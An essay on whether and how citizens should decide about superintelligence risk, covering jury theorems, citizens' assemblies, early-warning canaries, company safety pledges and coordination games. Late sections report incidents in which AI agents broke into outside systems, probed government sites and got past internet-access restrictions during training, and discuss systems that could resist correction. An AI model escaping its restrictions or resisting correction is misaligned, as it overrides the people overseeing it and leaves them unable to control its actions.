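Even a competent surgeon needs the patient's consent. If AI developers are about to expose eight billion people to a risk of death, those people seem to have a similar claim to be asked.

Taken literally, though, requiring consent would forbid almost everything. Every new road puts somebody at risk, so one objector could block it. A vote doesn't solve this, because if 60 per cent accept the risk, the other 40 per cent still haven't consented to it. Brennan makes a related argument against democracy in general, that a vote gives people a say over others as well as themselves, and that nobody has a basic right to run other people's lives.

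The argument from consent therefore supports the weaker claim that when a risk falls on everyone and individual consent is impossible, everyone should have a fair share in deciding whether to take it. Brennan's objection doesn't defeat this claim, because a small group of competent voters would also be deciding for others, and for many more of them. But the argument also applies across national borders. A system built in California could kill people in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections, and no election includes people who haven't been born.

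Supporters of public authority usually add that experts should estimate what will happen and citizens should judge whether it is worth the risk. For example, Bostrom's two calculations of how long to delay superintelligence differ so widely mainly because only one includes possible future people. A computer scientist can improve the risk estimates in either calculation, but she has no more authority than any other citizen to decide which people should count.

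The two jobs partly overlap. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide that the evidence for a claim is strong enough, because how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A laboratory that reports "no evidence of dangerous behaviour" after a hundred tests has decided that a hundred are enough. Few people would object if the danger is a rude answer, but if it is an epidemic, citizens might reasonably want the laboratory to run a hundred thousand.

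### A hundred and one voters

Some defenders of democracy go further and argue that large groups are more likely to be right. They rely on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right, independently of the others. Condorcet showed that if this probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

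With three voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right about 17 per cent of the time and exactly two are right about 41 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time, which is barely better than one voter. For 101 voters, a majority needs at least 51 correct votes, so we add up the chances of 51, 52 and so on up to 101:

P(majority is right) = Σ C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101

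Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With p at 0.55, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters it would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If voters are slightly worse than a coin toss, each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

Independence is the condition that causes the most trouble. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in the mathematical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything influencing several voters at once, such as a witness they all heard or a concept they all use, tends to make them right together or wrong together.

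Suppose that all 101 voters rely on the same briefing about AI. Three times in four the briefing is sound, and each voter who reads it is right 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise it is misleading, and each is right only 40 per cent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 per cent of the time, exactly as before. But the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time with a sound briefing and about 2 per cent with a misleading one:

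0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.74

So the majority's reliability falls from 84 per cent to 74. The group "cannot beat the facts", as the encyclopedia puts it. A majority of a million voters would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because the briefing would mislead nearly all of them in the remaining quarter of cases.

Nobody can say how often the briefing would be sound when the event is unprecedented. Courts can learn from past cases how far to trust fingerprints, but there are no past singularities against which to check forecasts. Everyone draws on the same short record of AI progress and many of the same analogies. People also share some errors, such as underestimating exponential growth, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that nearly all voters make.

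This weakens the mathematical case for democracy, but it doesn't strengthen the case for experts, because AI specialists read the same papers and rely on the same tests. A committee of twenty who trained in similar laboratories may judge little better than one of them would alone.

A citizens' panel can partly address the problem. Discussion makes members' opinions less independent, since they end up sharing their sources, but it also gives each member more information. If organisers let only one team write the briefing, they recreate the example above. They could instead have opposing experts write rival briefings and let members call their own witnesses.

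The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. "Will this system deceive its operators?" has one, even if nobody knows it yet. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct answer to "Is a 1 per cent risk of extinction acceptable?" If there isn't, a large majority is evidence only of what people want, and the public's claim to decide rests on fairness instead.

### Different ways of thinking

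In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on differences in how voters think than on how many there are. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that under certain conditions a diverse group solves problems better than a group of the most able people. Able people often think alike and get stuck at the same point, while someone with a different approach may see a way forward.

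She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which eleven jurors are ready to convict and one isn't sure. As they argue, different jurors notice different weaknesses in the evidence, and eventually all twelve agree to acquit. Variety also helps when people vote without discussion. If one voter judges candidates on economic competence and another on social policy, they tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

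Landemore admits that if most citizens share a wrong belief, majority rule will amplify it. She thinks the worst case is unlikely in a free society, because people would have to be both badly informed and very similar in their thinking. That is plausible for familiar subjects, but citizens might well be both when the subject is superintelligence, since most of what they know about it comes from the same few companies, news reports and films. Critics of her wider theory have similarly complained that she says too little about where citizens get their ideas.

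Hong and Page's model also requires that when one member finds a better answer, the others can recognise it. The jurors could do this because the facts they needed had come out at the trial. A panel discussing life after a singularity might have no way to tell an excellent forecast from a terrible one.

Varied groups are more promising for finding outcomes that nobody has listed. In the earlier example, officials overlooked that people might gradually lose the ability to run anything important without AI. A hospital porter who had worked through a computer failure might have thought of it. Other members of the group could see that the idea was worth investigating without knowing how likely it was.

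In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), Landemore now goes well beyond an advisory role for citizens, proposing that people chosen by lot replace career politicians and govern as temporary stewards of the common good. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Does 21st Century Politics Still Need Politicians?* (2026) contrasts her view with a speech in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, promised that AI would benefit all Canadians. Landemore and Peter MacLeod, who has organised citizens' deliberations in Canada for more than twenty years, doubt that the present political system can keep such a promise. They may be right, but a government of people chosen by lot would have as little evidence about superintelligence as Carney's does.

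### Advice from machines that do not exist yet

If people can't understand the stakes, perhaps they should wait for a machine that can. I. J. Good hoped in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine might tell us how to keep it under control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that because a superintelligence would probably be right more often than we are on most topics, we should defer to its opinion where we can, including on questions about values. Its designers could ask it to work out what we would want if we knew more and had thought about it for longer, instead of writing today's moral opinions into it and risking a permanent mistake.

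This answer takes human ignorance more seriously than the others do. But it can't help people decide whether to build the first superintelligence, because nobody could ask for the system's advice until somebody had already taken the risk of building it. Less capable systems could advise earlier, though people would have to judge how far to trust them.

Even with a perfectly reliable adviser, somebody would have to choose whose wishes count in working out what "we" would want, and what to do when those wishes conflict. People who disagree about that now might still disagree after a thousand years of reflection. The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't make someone their boss, and his point about human experts applies here too. He accepts that some citizens are wiser than others, but he opposes giving them extra power because nobody can identify them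 beyond reasonable doubt and the people left out could fairly object.

### Who gains from an unknowable future

All four answers so far take talk of an incomprehensible future at face value. Belsunces Gonçalves asks who benefits from such talk. He analyses public statements and documents by leading figures in AI, which he describes as "deep hype". In ordinary hype, people promise a product soon, and investors lose interest if it doesn't arrive. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so almost nothing that happens in the meantime can prove it false.

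Belsunces Gonçalves finds it unclear what artificial general intelligence means, what it would be used for, when it would arrive and how it would make money. Sam Altman, for example, has said both that it could bring enormous abundance and that the world would mostly go on in the same way after it arrives. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers an identity system for a world full of AI, so one of his companies sells protection against problems that another may create. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that warnings of extinction and promises of paradise both make the people who issue them look like humanity's proper guardians and draw attention away from present harms such as biased software and lost jobs.

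His evidence shows what these people have said, but it is much weaker on why they said it or whether it changed any law. He also treats both hopes and fears as hype, so it is hard to think of a statement about the far future that would count against his theory. He goes too far in treating general intelligence as technically infeasible. That claim was already disputed in 2025, and the acceleration METR and Epoch AI have measured since then makes it a poor basis for policy.

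But his point about power doesn't depend on feasibility. If the consequences of superintelligence were beyond human comprehension, Altman and Andreessen couldn't comprehend them either. A company that tells citizens the future is too strange for them to judge, and then asks them to trust its own plans for it, is contradicting itself and asking for authority that nobody can check.

Fisher and Severini add that believing a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Suppose two companies would each rather spend an extra year on safety if the other did too. If each expects the other to wait, both can wait. If each believes the technology is coming whatever anyone does, neither wants to be second, and both race. Everyone's prediction of a race then comes true, although a different expectation would have prevented it. Vinge's argument that a ban only ensures somebody else develops the technology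 first may be correct about a particular rivalry, but repeating it as a law of nature makes it harder to find out whether it is.

Anders Sandberg saw a similar danger among singularity enthusiasts in the 1990s. He worried that people who see the singularity as destined and too powerful for anyone to influence will feel helpless. People who feel helpless don't go to public meetings, so the few who think they can influence events face less opposition.

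In a 1998 symposium, the Australian writer Damien Broderick argued that a technological singularity called for hard thinking and public discussion instead of reverence. If people put off the discussion because it seemed too frightening or too silly, they would lose their chance to influence its course. Broderick thought that perhaps nothing in human history except game theory and the laws of physics would be much of a guide after the middle of the twenty-first century. He wanted the discussion early because people could still influence the path towards a singularity, even if what lay beyond it was obscure.

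Broderick's argument is compatible with the criticism of deep hype, because people can discuss an extreme possibility in public and still ask each speaker what evidence would prove them wrong and what they stand to gain.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a general difficulty with discussing a technology early. When a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car was especially concerned about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Half a century later, everyone could see the traffic jams and the suburbs, but millions of people needed a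 car to get to work.

EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act in time. They might not be able to act in time with a superintelligence, because a system that could resist correction would make later control impossible, not just expensive. This would worsen both parts of Collingridge's dilemma, since legislators would know less about the technology early on and have less power to control it later.

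Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct when they turn out badly. For AI, that might mean licences that expire, or a rule that no power grid may depend on a system nobody can switch off. Citizens can debate such measures without a forecast of the world in 2060. They can also decide early who may authorise a dangerous training run and who must be able to stop it. Those decisions require much less knowledge than deciding what the system should eventually do.

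### Two questions for a citizens' assembly

A proposal from August 2026 divides the work in roughly this way. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers four jobs that governments might give to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence and deliberates:

- **Setting values.** Members decide what society wants from AI and how much risk it should bear to get it. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at this.
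- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Xiyue would leave this to specialists, because it needs speed and specialised knowledge, and because sharing the details could be dangerous.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials act, but within limits that an assembly has set beforehand.
- **Reviewing what happened.** Members judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

The proposal is a blog post and offers reasoning, not results. One way to test it is to try it on two questions.

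Suppose that AI agents in a security test have reached computers outside the company, and investigators need to know whether someone misconfigured the network or the model found a new way through it. By Xiyue's criteria, this is clearly a job for specialists. The logs need to be read that night, and publishing a full description of the method might help someone repeat it. A vote would add nothing, because which explanation is true doesn't depend on fairness or consent.

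Now suppose a company wants to train a model that could bring forward treatments for several cancers by five years, and careful forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe between 0.1 and 5 per cent. In this case, an assembly is much better placed to decide whether the government should allow the training, because its members can hear from patients as well as forecasters and have several months to argue about how to weigh people who are dying now against everyone else.

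They can't judge for themselves whether 0.1 or 5 per cent is nearer the truth, and a single yes or no wouldn't show how much their answer depended on the figure. They could more usefully say what level of risk they would accept for that benefit, and who should bear the burden of proof when experts' estimates differ by a factor of fifty. If they said 0.5 per cent and put the burden on the company, the government could refuse permission until the company persuaded independent experts that the risk was below that level.

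The network question also includes a decision that citizens can help make. After two days the investigators may still not know what happened, and somebody must then decide whether the system stays on. That depends on how people weigh the harm of a shutdown against the chance of a second escape. There would be no time to convene an assembly at that point, but an assembly could have set the rule a year earlier.

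Limits set in advance work only if they fit the emergency that occurs, and nobody can list every emergency. An assembly could partly solve this problem by limiting what officials may do instead of describing the events. For example, it might let a minister shut down any AI system for up to thirty days, but require her to publish her reasons within a week and get parliament's approval to extend the shutdown.

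## How citizens have deliberated about AI, and how decisions can be prepared in advance

Citizens can help limit a risk only if someone convenes them in time and someone with power acts on their answer. Since 2023, groups of ordinary people in several countries have deliberated about AI, but mostly about the AI they already use.

### Forty citizens in Switzerland

One of the best-documented assemblies met over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran it with the University of Geneva. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the organisers' final report.

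The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by a weighted draw. They raised or lowered each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. For example, 44 per cent of everyone who answered had been to university, compared with 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the 40 people chosen.

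Only about one in forty of the people who got a letter volunteered, and they may have been unusually curious or worried about AI. A weighted draw can correct only for the traits it includes, and the centre doesn't list opinions about AI among them.

On the first day, the members heard a lecture on how AI works and questioned two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second day, they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups, and on the third they cut these to five. They spent the last day writing proposals and voting on them, with the text on a large screen so that everyone could watch the edits. The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI tools.

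None of the proposals is about superintelligence. Work became one of the five issues but loss of control did not, even though slightly more questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable (63 per cent) than about job losses (59 per cent). In its preamble, the assembly did call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

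One possible reason is that the members were addressing Swiss society and Swiss politicians, who can pay for retraining but can't stop a training run in California. Another possible reason is that much of their information came from one person, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, who gave the introductory lecture and spoke again on the second day. The members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people notice bias in a lecture much more easily than they notice that it left out a subject.

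In one proposal, the members call for lasting public funding for AI research and name EPFL among the possible recipients. They may well have reached this view independently, since 57 per cent of the questionnaire's respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Still, EPFL wasn't an ideal host, because it could gain from the recommendations.

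By the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether this came from learning something reassuring or from enjoying two weekends with people who work on AI. The centre calls the proposals a working basis for political debate and says it will explore ways to bring them into future initiatives, but politicians can still ignore them.

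### Polls that measure a change of mind

A deliberative poll is designed to measure how discussion changes people's opinions. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but doesn't take part in the discussions. If support for a rule rose from 50 to 62 per cent among participants, and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group, the deliberation would account for about 8 of the 12 points.

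Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll on AI in October 2025. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. They considered proposals from Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The act isn't about generative AI, so the poll didn't cover chatbots or superintelligence.

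The Colorado group, with 52 people, was too small to measure opinion precisely. Even in a perfect random sample of that size, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 points for the national group.

Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, criticises deliberative polls on other grounds. He sees them as interactive surveys that do not let citizens write proposals together, a task he considers much harder. The Swiss members did write their own proposals, and could choose which issues to address. A poll gives up that freedom to measure more clearly how opinions change. The loss is serious for a question as unfamiliar as superintelligence, because the organisers would have to think of all the options themselves.

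### Wider and thinner consultations

Since 2024, the Global Dialogues run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, have repeatedly asked roughly a thousand people from around 70 countries for their views on AI. Participants write answers online in their own words and vote on other people's answers, so the organisers can look for statements that very different groups support. The questions have mostly concerned current or near-term uses, such as advice from chatbots and AI companions.

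The project found that people tend to trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. Speakers at a July 2026 workshop in Seoul cited survey evidence of the same pattern, which may have come from this project. Voting on statements written by strangers involves little deliberation, though, because nobody has to answer an objection or spend a weekend learning about the subject.

The project's clearest practical effect came from earlier work with Anthropic. In 2023 about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. It later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, Anthropic decided what to ask and which answers to use. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine the purposes, designs and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google,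 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*. None of these companies has to let the public decide whether it should build a more powerful model.

Participants in the Seoul workshop also heard about a Korean citizens' assembly that used AI but didn't deliberate about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) explains that fifty randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district considered climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions online. AI helped those citizens express themselves, sorted their submissions and summarised them for the fifty residents. The assembly is therefore evidence about a method, not about what Koreans think of AI.

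At the end of the workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. They agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when exposed to real political incentives. The participants build such tools or work with them, so they had little reason to be pessimistic.

The same problem affects assemblies that use no AI. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion had a large effect partly because parliament had set it up and agreed beforehand to consider its recommendations. A parliamentary committee examined them, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 voters changed the constitution. No government had made a similar commitment to the Swiss members.

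### Five designs for a global assembly

A national assembly has limited power over a technology that affects every country. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, published five designs for global deliberation. Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, summarises them:

| Design | Who deliberates | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
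| Deliberative review | Regional panels that meet before a summit or scientific report and send delegates | The summit or the report's authors |
| Global assembly | A core group chosen by lot from many countries, plus community assemblies that organise themselves | Consensus reports, and a wider attempt to change how people talk about AI |
| Distributed dialogue | Local groups that partner organisations run to a common plan | A combined global report and local campaigns |
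| Collective intelligence | People recruited through digital platforms | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Existing assemblies, which an expert group pays to take up questions about AI | Mainly whoever each assembly already advises |

A global assembly chosen by lot has the best claim to speak for humanity, because everyone has roughly the same chance of a seat. But that equal chance could make its advice hard to enforce. If 100 seats were divided by population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. An American president would be unlikely to halt an American company on the recommendation of an assembly with four Americans.

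A deliberative review tied to a summit has a definite audience from the start, but the summit's hosts control the date and probably the question. Digital platforms can gather answers within weeks, but those answers are thin, as they were in the Global Dialogues. Distributed dialogue lets many more people meet face to face, although somebody has to combine hundreds of local reports and decide which disagreements to keep. A commissioning body could start soonest because it would use existing assemblies. The example given in the proposal is to ask a standing assembly on climate change about AI's environmental effects. That works well for questions about electricity and water, but no standing assembly covers machines that escape human control.

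By 2026 the designers had combined several of these ideas into what they call a Citizens' Track, which would run alongside official talks on AI. It began in March with an online workshop that Switzerland's foreign ministry helped to organise. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) records that more than 50 people attended and that they disagreed about fairly basic matters. Some objected to the word "citizen" because it can exclude refugees and immigrants. Others doubted that the United Nations would listen, or worried that expanding participation as fast as possible would copy the habits of big technology companies. Participants also heard from a global assembly that had just finished its transnational sessions on climate and food.

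The campaign published its plan in July. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) asks the organisers of international AI talks to create "docking points", fixed places in the process where they must hear and consider the findings of public deliberations. Davies also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that would connect them to global talks, and asks practitioners to share good briefing materials. Docking points would address the weakness that the Swiss assembly had and the Irish one avoided.

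The campaigners presented the plan in Geneva around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments dominate this event, which is separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. At a related meeting in the same city, participants helped design the Citizens' Track. They concluded that international talks on AI had created places to exchange views but hadn't yet made clear how anyone's views affected the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

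At the end of July the Citizens' Track had a white paper and a collection of more than 80 cases of public participation, but no dedicated budget for its next steps, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). The organisers hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would contribute to the next UN dialogue. In early September the website Citizens' Track on AI announced work to design those assemblies. So two years after the five designs appeared, supporters had built a network and a plan, but no global assembly on AI had met.

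### Rehearsing events

An assembly on superintelligence would have to discuss events nobody has lived through. Scenarios, which are detailed stories about what might happen, can help people imagine them. In a role-playing exercise, participants change the story as it goes along by acting out the parts.

In a game called *Intelligence Rising*, for example, players lead governments and AI companies. They negotiate and choose what to research, and facilitators tell them what happens as a result. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races between players were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. The designers wrote the rules that make racing dangerous, so these results aren't forecasts. The games are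 better evidence of how sensible people behave when they fear that a rival is ahead.

Role-playing can also bring up possibilities nobody had listed. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped design war games during the Cold War, observed that a person can't list the things that would never occur to him, however carefully he thinks. In a game, he has to respond when another player does one of them.

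The main danger is that a vivid story becomes the only future people can picture. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was about 0.5 per cent for both and about 0.1 per cent for the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension, so the longer story seemed more plausible.

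Scenarios about AI have many more steps than that. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily miss this.

Citizens who had read only *AI 2027* would probably focus on that year, even though measurable progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Organisers could instead give different tables different stories. One might describe very fast progress, another slow adoption, and a third a country that banned advanced AI and later missed a cure it badly needed. Participants could then compare which decisions they would want made in advance in all three.

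### Canaries

People can't tell from scenarios when to act. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published as a paper in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) look for similar early warnings in AI research. They want the public to have a specific development to debate, and time to debate it before it arrives.

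Their method starts with an event that people want to be warned about and then has three steps:

- **List the milestones.** Researchers interview or survey many kinds of experts about what would have to happen first. They ask each expert only about things she knows. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The researchers then turn each limit into a milestone.
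- **Draw the connections.** The experts make a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.
- **Pick the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, because reaching them would make many other advances possible. A bottleneck also qualifies, meaning a milestone that stands in the way of an important one and has no route around it.

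Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult at the mental abilities needed for most economically useful tasks. They took their milestones from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience, and drew the arrows themselves. One candidate canary was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts the system can separate and recombine. On their map, this ability leads to grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts and flexible memory. Flexible memory was the second candidate, because it would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as quantities and people's intentions.

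The two of them drew the map without the expert panel the method calls for, so they present it only as an illustration. The map also doesn't include a test for flexible memory, so in 2026 people could still argue about whether AI systems have it. If a canary is to trigger a public decision, enthusiasts and sceptics need to agree in advance on how to measure it.

Their other example is voter manipulation. They suggest interviewing the people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. One plausible answer in 2021 was that voters stopped chatting when they realised they were talking to a bot, so an improvement in bots' language skills would be a warning sign. Fluent chatbots became widely available the following year, but no government had arranged for citizens to deliberate when that sign appeared.

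Some alarms will be false. Suppose that the event has a 5 per cent chance of happening within a year, and that the canary gives a warning 80 per cent of the time when the event is coming and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. Then the chance that a warning is correct is:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

About five warnings in six would be false. That error rate is acceptable if a warning leads to a public hearing, but probably not if it shuts down an industry. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold because wasting some effort on monitoring is better than missing a major change. A low threshold makes most sense if the first response takes few resources and people can escalate it as evidence accumulates.

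The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Suppose it takes a month to confirm a sign, six months to recruit and run an assembly, and 40 months to pass a law, as with the EU's AI Act. A canary would then have to appear almost four years in advance. If citizens had already deliberated and parliament had already passed the necessary powers, two months might be enough.

Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that some milestones could lead to rapid progress and leave little time to respond. They also warn that a good map of what AI lacks could help developers build it faster. Their method doesn't say which events deserve a warning system, but they suggest that the people whom AI affects might help choose them. A citizens' assembly could do this without forecasting anything.

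### Promises that depend on a warning

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated warning sign appears. Its advantage is that people choose the response while they are calm and don't yet know who will lose out. A useful one names the sign, the action, who decides whether the sign has appeared, and who can cancel the promise.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by many prominent scientists and public figures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This gives the public an unusually large role, since the ban would continue without their consent even if every scientist was satisfied.

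But the statement doesn't include a way to measure public buy-in. The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. If a later poll found 55 per cent in favour of building it, supporters could call that buy-in, and opponents could reply that most respondents had barely thought about the subject. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge different kinds of regulation. An assembly, perhaps followed by a referendum, would be a better test.

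Most of the statement's signatories didn't control an AI laboratory, so it was also a demand on other people. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, had a similar limit. Its supporters include teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and campaigners for a pause, so opposition to handing over control extends well beyond the AI safety community. But an organisation's endorsement doesn't show that its members discussed the issue.

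### What became of the companies' promises

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten policy without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

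Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and nobody is safer. But that was just as true in 2023, when keeping the promise required no sacrifice because no model had come close to triggering it. A promise to pause is worth having because competition gives companies a reason not to pause. The public had no part in making Anthropic's promise or in cancelling it.

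In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it had decided to pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

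These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop within days, far faster than any legislature could force it to. They are weaker evidence for conditional commitments, because OpenAI chose its response after each incident and kept control of the restart. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that training would resume when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. The public learned about the pauses from announcements and had no say in which safeguards would be enough.

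Employees put pressure on governments instead. Their July letter had over 1,300 signatures by September. Citizens could learn from it that people close to the technology were worried, but the employees were asking officials to act, not the public.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, reports in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that Amodei promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems like an employee's. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei also hoped for "democratic coordination" on safety limits that companies would share, and for coordination between countries, but he did not commit to either.

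On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. As described, the accord provides people who might notice a danger but does not set out in advance how to respond if they do. The public had no part in it beyond having elected the president.

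### Hunting a stag together

Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries can't slow down alone mostly because they lack trust in one another. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, which game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave and catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. A hunter leaves only if she expects somebody else to, just as the two companies race only because each expects the other to.

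Suppose a company gains 10 from a shared slowdown, 4 from racing ahead, and 0 from slowing down while a rival races. If p is the chance that everyone else slows down, slowing down is worth 10p on average, so the company should do it if p is above 0.4. With one rival, this only requires that the rival be more than 40 per cent likely to slow down. With five rivals who are each independently 80 per cent likely to keep their word, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent, and the company should race. If each were 90 per cent likely, the chance would be about 59 per cent, and the company should slow down. A modest increase in trust can therefore change what everyone does.

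On this view, Anthropic's 2023 promise committed it to restraint whatever its rivals did. A better promise would be to slow down if the others do, with some way for all of them to check. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness every side trusts. They welcome the evaluators but argue that a rival has little reason to trust inspectors whom a laboratory has brought in to apply its own risk thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

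The argument depends on how the players value winning. If a company thought catastrophe very unlikely, it might put the value of racing while others slowed down at 12 instead of 4. It would then race even if it was certain that everyone else would slow down, so better assurance wouldn't help. Landemore and Tang reject this description of the problem, but some executives and officials may well see it that way. For them, only a penalty or a changed view of the danger would make slowing down worthwhile.

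An assembly also could not inspect a data centre, so it would have to rely on the evaluators for facts. The assembly's independence might make its verdict on the risk harder to dismiss as a trick by one side. But the Chinese and American governments would both have to let their citizens take part freely, and either could reject the result.

### Calls for a pause at the end of 2026

Late in 2026, the demands became more urgent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, mentions an open letter in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked employees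 of the leading companies to consider leaving.

Wang also wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that most AI leaders know how unpopular such a handover would be but have no better plan for what happens after superintelligence. He complains that they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people and wiser AI systems will work out the rest.

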